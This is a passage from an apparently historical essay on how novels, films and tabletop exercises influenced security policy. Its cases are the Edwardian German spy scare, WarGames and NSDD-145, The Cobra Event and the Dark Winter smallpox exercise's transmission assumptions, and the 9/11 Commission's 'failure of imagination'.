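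Kell did eventually find real spies, and Andrew bases his defence of the bureau on them. They worked for German naval intelligence and wanted naval secrets. Winston Churchill, then Home Secretary, helped Kell by signing warrants that covered all of a suspect's letters; earlier warrants had each covered a single letter. The bureau discovered that several agents were sending their letters through a London shopkeeper, Karl Ernst. By Hiley's count, four spies whom the bureau detected by reading Ernst's post stood trial between 1911 and 1914. The agents were often poor recruits, and one used the alias "Sherlock Holmes".

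Historians have much better figures for the war itself. Andrew, in *World War I*, reports from German archives that at least 120 spies came to Britain during the war. *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* gives 129 as the total in Thomas Boghardt's 2004 study of German covert operations, and adds that the spies were ineffective. Even the higher number is less than 3% of the 5,000 that Le Queux imagined in peacetime. Sources disagree more about how many spies the British caught. Andrew says 65, while the London Review of Books article treats 31 as the better estimate.

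Historians also dispute MI5's most famous early success. When Britain declared war on 4 August 1914, Kell sent the police a coded signal to make arrests, and the story spread that they had seized 21 of the 22 German spies in the country. In 1985 Hiley largely accepted the story. He conceded that the men may not have formed a single network, but argued that the arrests had destroyed Germany's pre-war organisation. He named eight senior officials who had believed the same. The summary of his 1988 article, *Spying for the Kaiser*, called the public's obsession with German spies "well-founded".

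Hiley later compared the surviving lists of suspects and arrests and changed his mind. Seven of the people on MI5's list of arrests were probably not in Britain at the time, including Gustav Steinhauer, who ran the spies from Germany. Hiley concluded that Kell's signal had led to only eight arrests and that the famous round-up was a "complete fabrication". Andrew rejected this in *The Defence of the Realm*, his authorised history of MI5. A review of the book in the London Review of Books leaves open the possibility that Kell exaggerated.

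Andrew supports the traditional account with Steinhauer's memoirs, in which the Kaiser rages for two hours about the incompetence of his intelligence officers. Andrew argues that Steinhauer would hardly have invented such an attack on himself. But Hiley had pointed out in 1985 that a journalist compiled these memoirs, and had advised historians to use them only where other evidence agreed. The lists are better evidence for the number of arrests. Andrew also observes that no remaining agent reported the British army's departure for France. This is harder to dismiss, though it might only mean that Germany's agents were few and not very good.

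Le Queux had described thousands of agents preparing the ground for an invasion of Britain, but the real spies were a handful of people looking for naval information. Still, British policy often followed the novels. Kell's office compiled a register of 30,000 foreign residents. In 1911 Parliament changed the Official Secrets Act so that prosecutors in spying cases no longer had to prove a harmful purpose. From May 1915 the government interned 32,000 foreigners and sent another 20,000 home. The war and the newspapers had much to do with this, so the novels were not the only cause. But these measures made more sense against the thousands of agents Le Queux described than against the few spies Kell had caught by opening letters.

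### What WarGames got right

In *WarGames*, David Lightman, a schoolboy in Seattle, programs his computer to dial telephone numbers in a Californian town one after another, hoping to find a games company. One connects him to a computer at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. He works out a password that the machine's designer left behind and starts what he takes to be a game, Global Thermonuclear War. The computer shows NORAD's officers a Soviet attack that is not happening, then tries to find the launch codes to fire the missiles itself. David finally has it play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner.

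The screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, worried that nobody could dial into a NORAD computer, because it would surely have no outside line. They asked Willis Ware, a computer engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the military. Ware told them that the system was supposed to be closed, but that some officers liked to work from home at weekends and left a line open, so anyone who dialled the right number could get in. Fred Kaplan tells the story in *Dark Territory* (2016).

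Ware sat on a scientific advisory board of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. /Film's *Why Ronald Reagan Was Terrified Of A Beloved '80s Movie* notes that by 1983 he had been warning about connected computers for more than a decade. The film's central idea, that an outsider could reach a military computer by telephone, came from an expert qualified to judge whether it was possible.

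The second half of the plot had no such support. It depends on a computer that can launch missiles without human help. In the film, the military replaces its launch officers with this computer after too many of them refuse to turn their keys in a test. In reality, officers still had to turn the keys, so a hacker who reached a NORAD computer could not have fired a missile through it.

A milder version of the danger in WarGames was real. On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning screens. Officers checked the satellites and radars and soon established that no missiles were coming. No hacker was involved, and the computer made no decisions. But for several minutes its false warning misled people about whether a nuclear war had begun. An error of this kind was much more likely than a machine starting a nuclear war by itself.

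### Reagan's question

Reagan saw WarGames in June 1983. At a White House meeting on defence a few days later, he asked whether anyone else had seen it. Nobody had, so he described the plot in detail while the experts tried not to smirk, according to MEL Magazine's history of the film. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey promised to look into it, and a week later he reported that "the problem is much worse than you think".

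The exchange is famous mainly because of an article by Kaplan (2016), *WarGames and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*. The /Film article repeats his account, so it does not confirm it independently. Kaplan writes that Vessey got the answer by passing the question to Donald Latham, a former NSA analyst who was then the Pentagon's liaison to the agency. Latham knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications systems, and reasoned that those countries could one day do the same to the United States. He also knew Ware, an old friend who had been among the first to see this danger.

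Latham's reasons applied only to the break-in, though "much worse than you think" sounds, out of context, as if it applies to the whole film. They showed that a capable state could get into such systems, but did not support the idea of a computer starting a war.

On 17 September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which Latham had largely written. It warned that foreign states were extensively using technology to intercept communications and get into computers, and that terrorists and criminals could use it too, but it did not deal with machines that launch missiles. It gave the director of the NSA a leading part in protecting government systems.

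The film was probably not the only cause. In the summer of 1983, the FBI identified a group of young people in Milwaukee, the 414s, who had used home computers to break into dozens of systems, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Specialists at the NSA already understood the problem, but the film brought it to the president's attention. Tom Clancy's thrillers later drew a White House official, Richard Clarke, to the idea of aircraft as weapons in a similar way.

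### The dispute over civilian computers

NSDD-145 covered military secrets and also unclassified information that the government considered sensitive, much of which was stored on the computers of civilian departments. In October 1986 Reagan's national security adviser, John Poindexter, issued a policy under the directive that defined such information broadly enough to include financial, industrial or agricultural data.

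This alarmed people who did not want a secret military agency overseeing civilian computers, particularly one that also broke into such systems. Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat whom Kaplan calls a fiery defender of civil liberties, objected to a classified presidential order that blurred the line between military and civilian. The White House withdrew Poindexter's policy in March 1987. Brooks then sponsored a law to override the order, which Congress passed as the Computer Security Act of 1987. It made the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, responsible for security standards on the government's unclassified systems and gave the NSA the role of technical adviser.

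Brooks and his allies accepted that the computers were vulnerable but disputed who should have the power to fix the problem. An accurate answer to Reagan's question could still lead to a policy that went too far.

### Why the checks worked differently

The evidence for the claim was stronger in 1983 than in 1909. People would have reported suspicious Germans even if Germany had had no spies in Britain, because many Germans lived there, some of them took long walks or made sketches, and newspapers were telling readers that these were signs of spying. But the NSA could not have broken into Soviet and Chinese systems if such systems had been secure. Its success was evidence of a weakness, although it did not show that anyone had used the same weakness against the United States.

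The questions were different too. Reagan asked whether something could happen, and Vessey could answer no. Asquith's subcommittee had to examine the "nature and extent" of foreign spying in Britain, which assumed that the spying existed. Haldane and his colleagues sometimes rejected individual reports, but they had no independent source that could have shown them the reports were wrong overall. They could have asked the police to investigate all 76 cases and report how many were supported by evidence, but this would have taken a few months, and the government was under public pressure to act.

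The experts consulted in both countries had interests of their own. Edmonds ran a tiny section with almost no money, and Knightley thinks that his superior, General Ewart, saw the spy scare as a chance to expand his authority. Latham had come from the NSA, and the directive he wrote gave the NSA more power. His evidence was secret, so few people outside the government could have challenged it. The Americans did better partly because Congress could examine the remedy in public and change it, whereas the British plan of April 1909 was so secret that only one copy existed.

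Experts could also answer Reagan's question from experience, because the NSA had already done to other countries much of what he feared someone might do to the United States. Latham would have had far less evidence to draw on if Reagan had asked whether a computer could learn to start a war.

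## A bioterrorism novel and the Dark Winter exercise

In Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997), a scientist releases an engineered virus in New York. President Bill Clinton asked the Pentagon whether such an attack could really happen, much as Reagan had asked about *WarGames* nearly fifteen years earlier. In June 2001, a group of former officials spent two days responding to an imaginary smallpox attack in a tabletop exercise called Dark Winter. Both stories drew attention to real gaps in American public health. But Dark Winter's designers also had to decide how fast the disease would spread, and the figure they chose strongly influenced what the players learned.

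### How the novel reached Clinton

Michael Crowley writes in *Germs*, a review of a history of biological weapons, that a molecular biologist urged Clinton to read the novel in 1997 at Renaissance Weekend, a private gathering of prominent people. Clinton recommended it to friends and to Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House. After a White House meeting on another subject, Clinton took aside John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, and asked whether the plot was plausible.

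Liptak's *Pathogen induced collapse* quotes at length an account of that conversation, which also explains why the book impressed Clinton. Preston thanked more than a hundred experts, some of whom worked in Clinton's own administration, so the president was partly hearing his officials' worries back from a novelist. Preston also wrote in the preface that the science was "real or based on what is possible", but a possible attack can still be very unlikely.

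Experts soon rejected the idea of a virus like Preston's, but Time reports that the fears about the country's readiness were real. It quotes the scholar Martha Crenshaw, who wrote that Clinton met scientists and Cabinet members in April 1998 because he had read the novel. The scientists impressed him so much that he asked them to brief senior defence and health officials too.

### What the novel changed

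In November 1998, MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) complained that the government was about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on an exaggerated response to a work of fiction. Two months later, Clinton gave a different account to two *New York Times* reporters (American Presidency Project, *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad*, 1999). He mentioned the novel, but also the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the Tokyo subway attack, the Oklahoma City bombing and the size of the Soviet biological and chemical programmes. He said he had been raising the subject for six years.

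Presidents have reason to play down a thriller's influence, and journalists to play it up, but the dates mostly support Clinton's account. In 1996, the year before the novel appeared, Congress passed a law to train city emergency services to respond to attacks with weapons of mass destruction. In *Unprepared*, a history of health emergencies, Andrew Lakoff finds that a group of scientists and security specialists had been pressing for stronger biodefence since the mid-1990s.

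So the novel probably led to the meeting of April 1998, and it may have made the money come sooner, but there is no good evidence that it added any particular sum. It may also have affected which dangers Clinton thought about. He told the reporters that biological weapons troubled him more than chemical ones because a disease could spread, and he imagined terrorists hiring "a genius scientist" to alter one. This sounds like Preston's plot, but Clinton could also have got the idea from what he knew of the Soviet programme.

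### Two days at Andrews Air Force Base

Hamre later left the Pentagon to run the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, where he came up with the idea for Dark Winter. The organisers' page, Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, lists the main authors as Tara O'Toole and Thomas Inglesby, of a biodefence centre at Johns Hopkins University, and Randy Larsen and Mark DeMier, of the research company ANSER. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president. James Woolsey, a former head of the CIA, and William Sessions, a former head of the FBI, played their old roles, and Governor Frank Keating of Oklahoma played himself. Working journalists played the press, among them Judith Miller, who had interviewed Clinton about the novel.

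The *Dark Winter* script (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001) is set in December 2002. The National Security Council is about to discuss Iraqi troops near Kuwait when it learns of smallpox in Oklahoma City. Smallpox no longer exists in nature, so the president presumes an attack. There are 20 confirmed cases at the first meeting. Six days later there are 2,000 cases in 15 states, and a week after that there are 16,000 cases in 25 states and 1,000 deaths.

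In the script, the country has 12 million doses of vaccine, a realistic figure since the organisers put the true supply at between 7 and 12 million. The government had already ordered another 40 million, but did not expect the first until 2004. The players had to decide whether to vaccinate whole cities or only health workers and people who had met a patient, whether to keep 2.5 million doses for the armed forces, and how many to give the states. At later meetings they considered whether to isolate people by force, restrict travel and punish the spread of dangerous information. They also discussed how sure they had to be of the attacker's identity before striking back.

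According to the anthropologist Ronald Barrett's *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972* (2006), the players chose at the first meeting to vaccinate only contacts and essential workers, which would have used about a million doses. But they learned in the briefing for the second meeting that political pressure had grown and that 9 million doses had since gone to the states. Another 1.75 million had gone to the military, which left 1.25 million. Lakoff concludes that no decision open to the players could have averted disaster.

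The players still learned things that did not depend on the course of the epidemic. When a council member proposed putting the National Guard under federal control, a governor told him "That's not your function", and the attorney general replied that the Civil War had settled the question. The organisers' findings included this confusion between levels of government, a lack of spare capacity in hospitals and vaccine factories, and difficulty dealing with the press. Nunn told Congress a month later that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency".

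### Ten infections per case

The Dark Winter exercise assumed that each person with smallpox would infect ten others. At that rate, the third round of spread from a single case brings 1,000 new cases (10 × 10 × 10), compared with 27 if each person infects three others.

Dark Winter began with 3,000 infected people. At the last meeting, the players saw a chart on which the epidemic grew to 3 million cases by early February, with a million deaths. These numbers were "highly speculative", according to a note to the slide. At 3 infections per case, the same three rounds of transmission would have ended with 81,000 new cases, still a terrible epidemic but 37 times smaller.

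| Infections per case | First cases | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 throughout | 3,000 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 |
| 10 in round 1, then 2.5 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 75,000 | 187,500 |
| 10 throughout (Dark Winter) | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |

Most historical smallpox outbreaks spread far more slowly. *Transmission patterns of smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War. The first patients infected a median of 2 people each, and the median outbreak had 4 cases. Milton Leitenberg, an expert on biological weapons, similarly objected that 10 infections per patient was three times the historical average (Carnegie Endowment, 2006). J. Michael Lane, who had run the smallpox eradication programme at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), told Scientific American's *Uncertain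 Threat* that patients rarely infected more than two or three people, and that they usually felt too ill to get out of bed by the time they were infectious.

Dark Winter had also used European data. It drew on 34 outbreaks between 1958 and 1973 and took as its model the one in Yugoslavia in 1972, where the first carrier infected 11 people. Lakoff writes that the exercise used this outbreak because its rate would produce a cascading crisis, not because it was the most likely rate. Dark Winter had a reasonable basis for a high figure, though. Vaccination had protected many of the Europeans in those outbreaks, whereas most Americans in 2001 had no immunity, and smallpox had never broken out in a population so dense, mobile and unvaccinated. Barrett, a critic of the exercise, accepts that it makes sense to prepare for the worst case.

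Two British researchers, Raymond Gani and Steve Leach, tried to correct for immunity in a paper on how smallpox spreads. CIDRAP News' *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12* (December 2001) summarised their findings. They estimated that each case in a modern industrial country would infect 4 to 6 others, though the rate might briefly reach 10 to 12 before doctors recognised the disease and hospitals took precautions. They thought the estimates of 10 to 20 came from unusual outbreaks and those of about 2 ignored the immunity people already had.

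The figure of 10 is therefore defensible for the first round, but much less so for later rounds. Once doctors know they are dealing with smallpox, they isolate patients and vaccinate the people around them. *Detecting Differential Transmissibilities That Affect the Size of Self-Limited Outbreaks* finds that such measures cut transmission by about 75% in Europe between 1958 and 1973. That would reduce 10 infections per case to 2.5, as in the middle row of the table. Even the Yugoslav outbreak slowed. At its early rate of 11 infections per case, three rounds would have produced 1,463 new cases, but the whole epidemic had about 175. However, Yugoslavia had enough vaccine for its whole population, unlike the United States in the script.

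### Lessons that depended on the number

The shortage of vaccine would probably have mattered at the lower rate too. *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001) found that health authorities had given a median of 2,155 doses per case to stop past outbreaks. At that ratio, 12 million doses would cover about 5,600 cases. Dark Winter started with 3,000 cases, and one round of transmission at 3 infections per case would have brought the total to 12,000. The comparison is rough because the past outbreaks were much smaller, but it suggests the organisers were right to worry about the stockpile.

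The impression that nothing could stop the epidemic depended far more on the number of infections per case. Meltzer and colleagues, who worked mostly at the CDC, used 3 and called even that notably higher than most historical averages. In their model, an attack that infected 100 people ended within a year, after about 4,200 cases, if officials quarantined a quarter of the visibly ill each day and vaccination cut transmission by a third. The rate of spread mattered more than any other variable. If nobody intervened, doubling it increased the number of cases after a year more than a hundredfold.

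The players could not have known any of this. At the first meeting they read on a slide that a single case had historically infected 13 to 20 others, higher than the figure the authors used. Nobody briefed them on the many outbreaks that had ended after a few cases. The organisers could have run the last meeting twice, once at 3 infections per case and once at 10, so that the players could see which of their conclusions held at both rates. The same precaution would suit tabletop exercises on AI crises.

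*Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002) says the exercise was meant to examine the challenges that senior policymakers would face. An extreme rate of spread does little harm to that purpose, because a quarrel over the National Guard is informative however fast the disease spreads. The death toll became misleading when people outside the room treated it as a forecast. Vice President Dick Cheney and leading members of Congress received briefings on the exercise, which included a video of the imaginary outbreak. One committee chairman said he felt as if he had been "in the middle of a movie". When he asked his staff how the government had finally got the disease under control, they told him that it had not.

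### The anthrax letters

Three months after Dark Winter, someone began posting letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Anthrax does not normally spread between people, so the number of infections per case, which had governed the whole exercise, was effectively zero. Officials needed to find out who had come into contact with the letters and give them antibiotics quickly, not impose quarantines or close state borders. They were too slow to see the danger to postal workers, two of whom died after a letter to the Senate passed through their sorting centre in Washington.

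The exercise had been right about public communication. Early in the anthrax attacks, Health Secretary Tommy Thompson suggested that the first victim might have fallen ill after drinking from a stream. Barrett notes that thousands of people took antibiotics without symptoms or known contact with anthrax. Meanwhile, flu vaccination among Americans over 65 did not rise significantly, though flu was the greater risk to them.

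Dark Winter had also pointed towards the wrong kind of attacker. In the script, a memo to the FBI director rates the chance that a domestic group or individual acted without a state's help as "virtually zero", and a defector officials consider highly credible blames Iraq. The memo is about smallpox, though, and it allows that a domestic group could carry out an anthrax attack. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, had sent the letters. He died before trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not conclusive. If the FBI was right, Preston's lone scientist was closer to the real attacker than anything in Dark Winter.

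### The smallpox vaccination programme

In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a programme to vaccinate Americans against smallpox before any attack. It was voluntary for civilians and had a target of 10.5 million people, starting with about half a million health workers. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, had referred to Dark Winter several times, according to Scientific American, and the plan rested partly on mock scenarios and mathematical models. But the government was also reacting to 11 September and the anthrax letters, and it was preparing to invade Iraq, which it suspected of having biological weapons. Dark Winter was probably not the largest influence on the plan.

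By the end of 2003 only about 39,000 civilians had received the vaccine, less than 0.4% of the target. The armed forces, which could order their members to take it, vaccinated around half a million. Lane had argued for vaccinating a core group of about 40,000 people in advance and, if an attack came, anyone who had been in contact with a patient. The number of civilians vaccinated was close to the size of his core group, though the government never adopted his plan.

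Many health workers declined the vaccine because of its risks, and reports of heart problems in the spring of 2003 put off more of them. The script of Dark Winter suggests that as many as one person in 5,000 might have a serious complication. At that rate, vaccinating 10.5 million people would have seriously harmed about 2,100. To judge whether this was worth it, officials needed to know how likely an attack was, and they could not learn that from an exercise that begins with one. Donald Henderson, who led the worldwide eradication of smallpox and founded the Johns Hopkins centre, had called the likelihood small in 1999.

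The stockpile grew much faster than the number of people vaccinated. In 2005 O'Toole, Inglesby and Larsen helped lead another smallpox exercise, Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Atlantic Storm*, with former world leaders as the players. Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack* reports that by then the United States had enough vaccine for its whole population. With a different supply in the script, the players faced a different problem: whether countries with vaccine would share it with those without.

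## The 11 September attacks and the charge of failed imagination

On 11 September 2001, less than three months after Dark Winter, nineteen members of al Qaeda hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. About 3,000 people died. *Institutionalizing Imagination* (Miller, 2015) examines the official inquiry's best-known verdict, that the country's "most important failure" had been one of imagination. Novelists should have been able to help with a failure of that kind, but a best-selling novelist had already described a similar attack, and people in at least four parts of the government had thought of one too.

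*Foresight—and Hindsight*, chapter 11 of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, describes failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The commission used "failure of imagination" partly to mean that officials had underestimated the scale of the danger. Al Qaeda had killed fewer than 50 Americans before the 11 September attacks. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, was among the most alarmed officials in Washington. Yet a week before the attacks, when he urged the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, to picture the day after a successful strike, he wrote of hundreds of dead Americans, not thousands.

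Policy failed because neither President Clinton nor President Bush did much about al Qaeda's refuge in Afghanistan, since officials thought an invasion practically inconceivable. For capabilities, the government relied on Cold War institutions. NORAD, the command in *WarGames*, watched for aircraft coming from abroad, and the FBI had no good way to combine what its agents in different cities knew. Management failed because nobody took charge of cases that crossed from one agency to another. In January 2000 the CIA lost track of two future hijackers in Bangkok, who then flew to Los Angeles unnoticed. The NSA could have worked out one man's probable full name from its own database, but it was waiting for another agency to ask.

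To remedy the first failure, the Commission wanted a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". This would take more than an expert who could think of using aircraft as weapons, which was not hard to imagine because Al Qaeda had already carried out suicide bombings with trucks and a boat.

### Five versions of the attack

Tom Clancy's thriller *Debt of Honor* debuted at number one on the *New York Times* bestseller list in 1994. Washingtonian's *Tom Clancy Talks About How Jack Ryan Would Handle Osama bin Laden* (2013) summarises the ending, in which a pilot flies a passenger jet into the Capitol during a joint session of Congress, killing the president, most of the legislators and the Supreme Court.

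In 1998 Clarke ran a paper exercise in which terrorists seized a Learjet, a small business jet, on the ground in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards Washington. He asked officials from the Pentagon, the Secret Service and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulated airline security, what they could do. The Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters from a base in Virginia, but they would need the president to set the rules for using force, and there was no procedure for asking him. According to the Commission, the exercise ended without a clear answer.

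FAA analysts had considered suicide hijackings since at least March 1998. Their August 1999 paper on the hijacking threat from Osama bin Laden listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among a few main scenarios. The analysts called it "an option of last resort" and thought it unlikely, because it would leave no room for the "dialogue" that al Qaeda needed if it wanted to free Omar Abdel Rahman, a cleric in an American prison.

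FAA officials again discounted the idea of a suicide hijacking when they briefed airlines and airports in 2000 and early 2001. The 9/11 Commission's *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks* quotes their reason: "we have no indication that any group is currently thinking in that direction". Yet they had thought about how such a hijacker might behave. In the spring of 2001, the FAA told airports that a hijacker who wanted to die in a spectacular explosion would probably prefer a domestic flight, according to a newspaper article reposted on the blog This Modern World.

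Two other versions were less widely known. In March 2000 a Justice Department lawyer, apparently on his own initiative, wrote 34 pages on the law of shooting down aircraft. The 9/11 Commission's *Notes* quote his view that a fuelled Boeing 747 could destroy virtually any building in the world. During early planning for a 2001 military exercise called Positive Force 01, someone suggested simulating a hijacked airliner flying in from overseas and crashing into the Pentagon. The planners rejected the idea because they thought it was too unrealistic and would distract from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea.

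| Version | What it had in common with the real attack | What was different |
|---|---|---|
| *Debt of Honor*, 1994 | A passenger jet hits a government building in Washington | The pilot is an airline captain acting alone |
| Clarke's exercise, 1998 | Terrorists seize a plane inside the United States | The plane is small and carries explosives |
| FAA paper, 1999 | Al Qaeda hijackers intend to die | Analysts expect them to try hostage-taking first |
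| Justice Department memo, 2000 | A large jet full of fuel needs no bomb | The subject is the law on shooting it down |
| Exercise proposal, 2001 | A hijacked airliner hits the Pentagon | The flight comes from overseas |

Almost every element of the real attack appears somewhere in the table, but no row has them all. Someone who prepared in detail for just one version might have guarded business jets or watched flights from abroad. The security expert Bruce Schneier objects to planning against specific plots for much the same reason.

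The FAA's analysts considered the right scenario but judged it by the pattern of earlier hijackings, in which hijackers took hostages, made demands and negotiated. That pattern was real rather than fictional, but it narrowed their thinking much as a fictional template can. The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement No. 4* describes the "Common Strategy", which taught airline crews to play for time and, if necessary, to give hijackers what they wanted. The strategy assumed the same pattern, in which "suicide wasn't in the game plan". Experience supported it, because the longer a hijacking went on, the more likely it was to end peacefully, but the hijackers in those cases had all wanted to live.

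### What Clarke did with the idea

Clarke told the Commission that he owed his awareness of the danger from aircraft more to Clancy's novels than to warnings from the intelligence agencies. He said this after the attacks, and the commissioners do not record which novels he meant. Real events may also have influenced him, since a private plane crashed on the White House lawn the year *Debt of Honor* came out. Still, Clarke seems to have used the novels sensibly. He took an idea from them and tried it out on the officials who would have to respond.

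Clarke described his efforts under oath in March 2004, in the 9/11 Commission's *Day Two of the Eighth Public Hearing*. A month or two before the 1996 Atlanta Olympics, he inspected the security arrangements and was shocked that the FBI had not prepared for an attack from the air. The Defense Department declined to contribute, so he hurriedly put together an air defence with Treasury resources. He then tried to get a permanent system for Washington, with radar, helicopters, anti-aircraft guns and missiles. The Secret Service drew up the plans, but the Treasury, its parent department at the time, would not approve them, and Clarke could not get the White House budget office to pay for the system.

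Clarke told the Commission that "people tend to think you're nuts" when you recommend an air defence system for Washington before anyone has attacked the city. He persuaded the FAA to warn airlines about possible hijackings, but the commissioners wrote that he "did not, or could not" make the government work on defences that might stop hijackers from taking over a plane.

His plan for Washington dealt with a plane already on its way to a target. It would not have protected New York, and on 11 September its operators would have had minutes to decide whether to shoot down an airliner full of passengers. *Debt of Honor* would not have shown him how to stop the attack earlier, because Clancy's attacker already knows how to fly an airliner. Al Qaeda had to train its pilots, which took time and gave the authorities a chance to notice.

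### The four steps applied to aircraft

After Pearl Harbor, American intelligence analysts spent decades developing methods to anticipate surprise attacks, mainly by the Soviet Union. The Commission found that almost all the methods shared four steps. Analysts think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack. They choose in advance which observable signs, called indicators, would suggest that the most dangerous scenarios are becoming more likely. They collect intelligence on those indicators where feasible. Finally, the government adopts defences that would stop the most dangerous attacks or at least give earlier warning of them. These steps aren't specific to terrorism and would also suit AI risks.

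The CIA's Counterterrorist Center never analyzed how terrorists might use a hijacked plane as a weapon, although suicide attacks had become a principal tactic of Middle Eastern terrorists. The 9/11 commissioners believed that a red team would soon have identified the main constraint on such an attack. It required someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die, and terrorists had never had such a person before.

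Hijackers have only a few ways round this constraint. They could try to force the crew to crash the plane, as Samuel Byck meant to do in 1974 when he tried to seize an airliner in Baltimore and have its pilots fly into the White House. Police shot him before the plane could take off. But pilots who expect to die anyway have little reason to obey. A group could also recruit a qualified pilot. This was conceivable, because in 1999 an EgyptAir pilot had apparently flown his airliner into the sea. The remaining option was to train its own members, probably at a flight school with instructors and records.

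That reasoning leads to the indicators in the second step. The Commission's examples are possible terrorists training to fly large jets or trying to buy advanced flight simulators. Flying lessons are ordinary, so an analyst would recognize them as a warning only by knowing what the attackers lack.

Nobody had chosen these indicators, so nobody was collecting intelligence on them when two relevant reports arrived in the summer of 2001. In July an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote a memo suggesting that the Bureau look more closely at flight schools, because people linked to terrorist groups might be using them. The FAA learned of the memo only well after the attacks. In August immigration officers arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. The director of the CIA received a briefing about him headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". But the acting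 director of the FBI, whose own agents were investigating Moussaoui, did not hear of the arrest until 11 September. Clarke had been asking the agencies to report anything that looked even slightly unusual, but nobody told him about Moussaoui.

The fourth step, adopting defences, did not require intelligence about a particular plot. The FAA could have asked what would stop a hijacker who wanted to crash the plane. The commissioners thought any serious study of that question could have led to stronger cockpit doors, air marshals on domestic flights, a longer no-fly list and new instructions for crews.

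The FAA had designed its defences mainly against a bomber who puts explosives in a suitcase and stays off the flight. On 11 September the airlines' screening system picked out nine of the nineteen hijackers for extra scrutiny. According to the 9/11 Commission's staff, this meant only that the airlines scanned their checked bags for explosives or held the bags until the men had boarded. Selection had no effect on those who had checked no bags. The FAA's list of people whom airlines had to turn away or search more carefully had fewer than 20 names, although the State Department's watch list had tens of thousands.

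The FAA had reasons for its priorities, since a bomb had destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 and nobody had hijacked an American airliner for more than ten years. But its officials assumed that the next attacker would behave like earlier ones.

The Commission found one important exception to this neglect. Analysts had regularly applied the methods to al Qaeda's efforts to get chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including the kind that had alarmed Clinton in *The Cobra Event*. So the methods could work for a terrorist group as well as for the Soviet Union, and the government had people who knew how to use them.

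### Was this only hindsight?

Flight training may seem a better indicator than it was, because the people who suggest it already know what the hijackers did. Yudkowsky, who named the fallacy of generalising from fictional evidence, has also written about hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to vastly overestimate how predictable it was. Overcoming Bias' *Bias-awareness bias, or was 9/11/01 a “black swan”* quotes him recalling that, soon after the attacks, he expected someone to find minor intelligence warnings, and then the hindsight would begin. The post also warns that people can be too quick to see a bias where there may be none.

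Dated documents show that the FAA's paper, Clarke's exercise and the Pentagon proposal all came before the attacks, so the commissioners did not invent the idea afterwards. It is harder to say whether anyone could have known that this idea deserved more attention than the others.

The commissioners complained that Clinton and Bush had received a "narrow and unimaginative menu of options" for action against al Qaeda. In a review of the report, quoted by Miller, the federal judge and legal scholar Richard Posner called this "hindsight wisdom at its most fatuous". Posner thought the options had been varied and imaginative, but that political or operational obstacles had made them all infeasible. The Commission's own evidence supports him on this point, since the country's top general had developed as many as 13 options for strikes and recommended none of them. But Posner's criticism concerns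 military action in Afghanistan and does not apply to the four steps.

Posner made a broader case in his book *Preventing Surprise Attacks*. According to Anderson (2005), in *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks*, Posner concluded that there are strong limits, probably already reached, on what anyone can do to prevent serious surprise attacks. A summary from the Hoover Institution, which co-published the book, adds that the Commission neglected the scholarship on the subject. That criticism is not entirely fair, because the Commission's chapter on foresight opens with Roberta Wohlstetter, whose *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic study.

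Wohlstetter distinguished signals, which point to what an enemy is about to do, from noise, the mass of irrelevant or conflicting information around them. She wrote that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event, but beforehand it is obscure and could mean several things. According to an article from the Hoover Institution, she also found that false alarms had made officials less sensitive to warnings in 1941, and that secrecy and bureaucratic barriers had kept analysts from connecting the clues.

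Analysts faced a great deal of noise before 11 September too. Clarke told the Commission that over five or six years the agencies had produced tens of thousands of reports on terrorist threats, and probably hundreds of thousands. Even 100,000 reports in six years would come to about 46 a day. Clarke thought analysts could be forgiven for not remembering an old report that al Qaeda had considered using aircraft as weapons. Nobody could corroborate the two most prominent reports of aircraft plots from 1998. One described a plot to fly a plane full of explosives into an American city, and the other a Libyan plan to crash one into the World Trade Center.

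The FAA's reports were fewer but not much clearer. JURIST's *Declassified report on aviation security [9/11 Commission]* (2005) reports that the agency had at least 52 warnings about al Qaeda between April and September 2001, none specific enough to trigger particular precautions. The Village Voice's *Fear of Flying* breaks down this figure: the FAA's security division had prepared 105 intelligence summaries, of which 52 mentioned Bin Laden. Five of the 52 discussed hijacking, and two discussed suicide operations, but not with planes.

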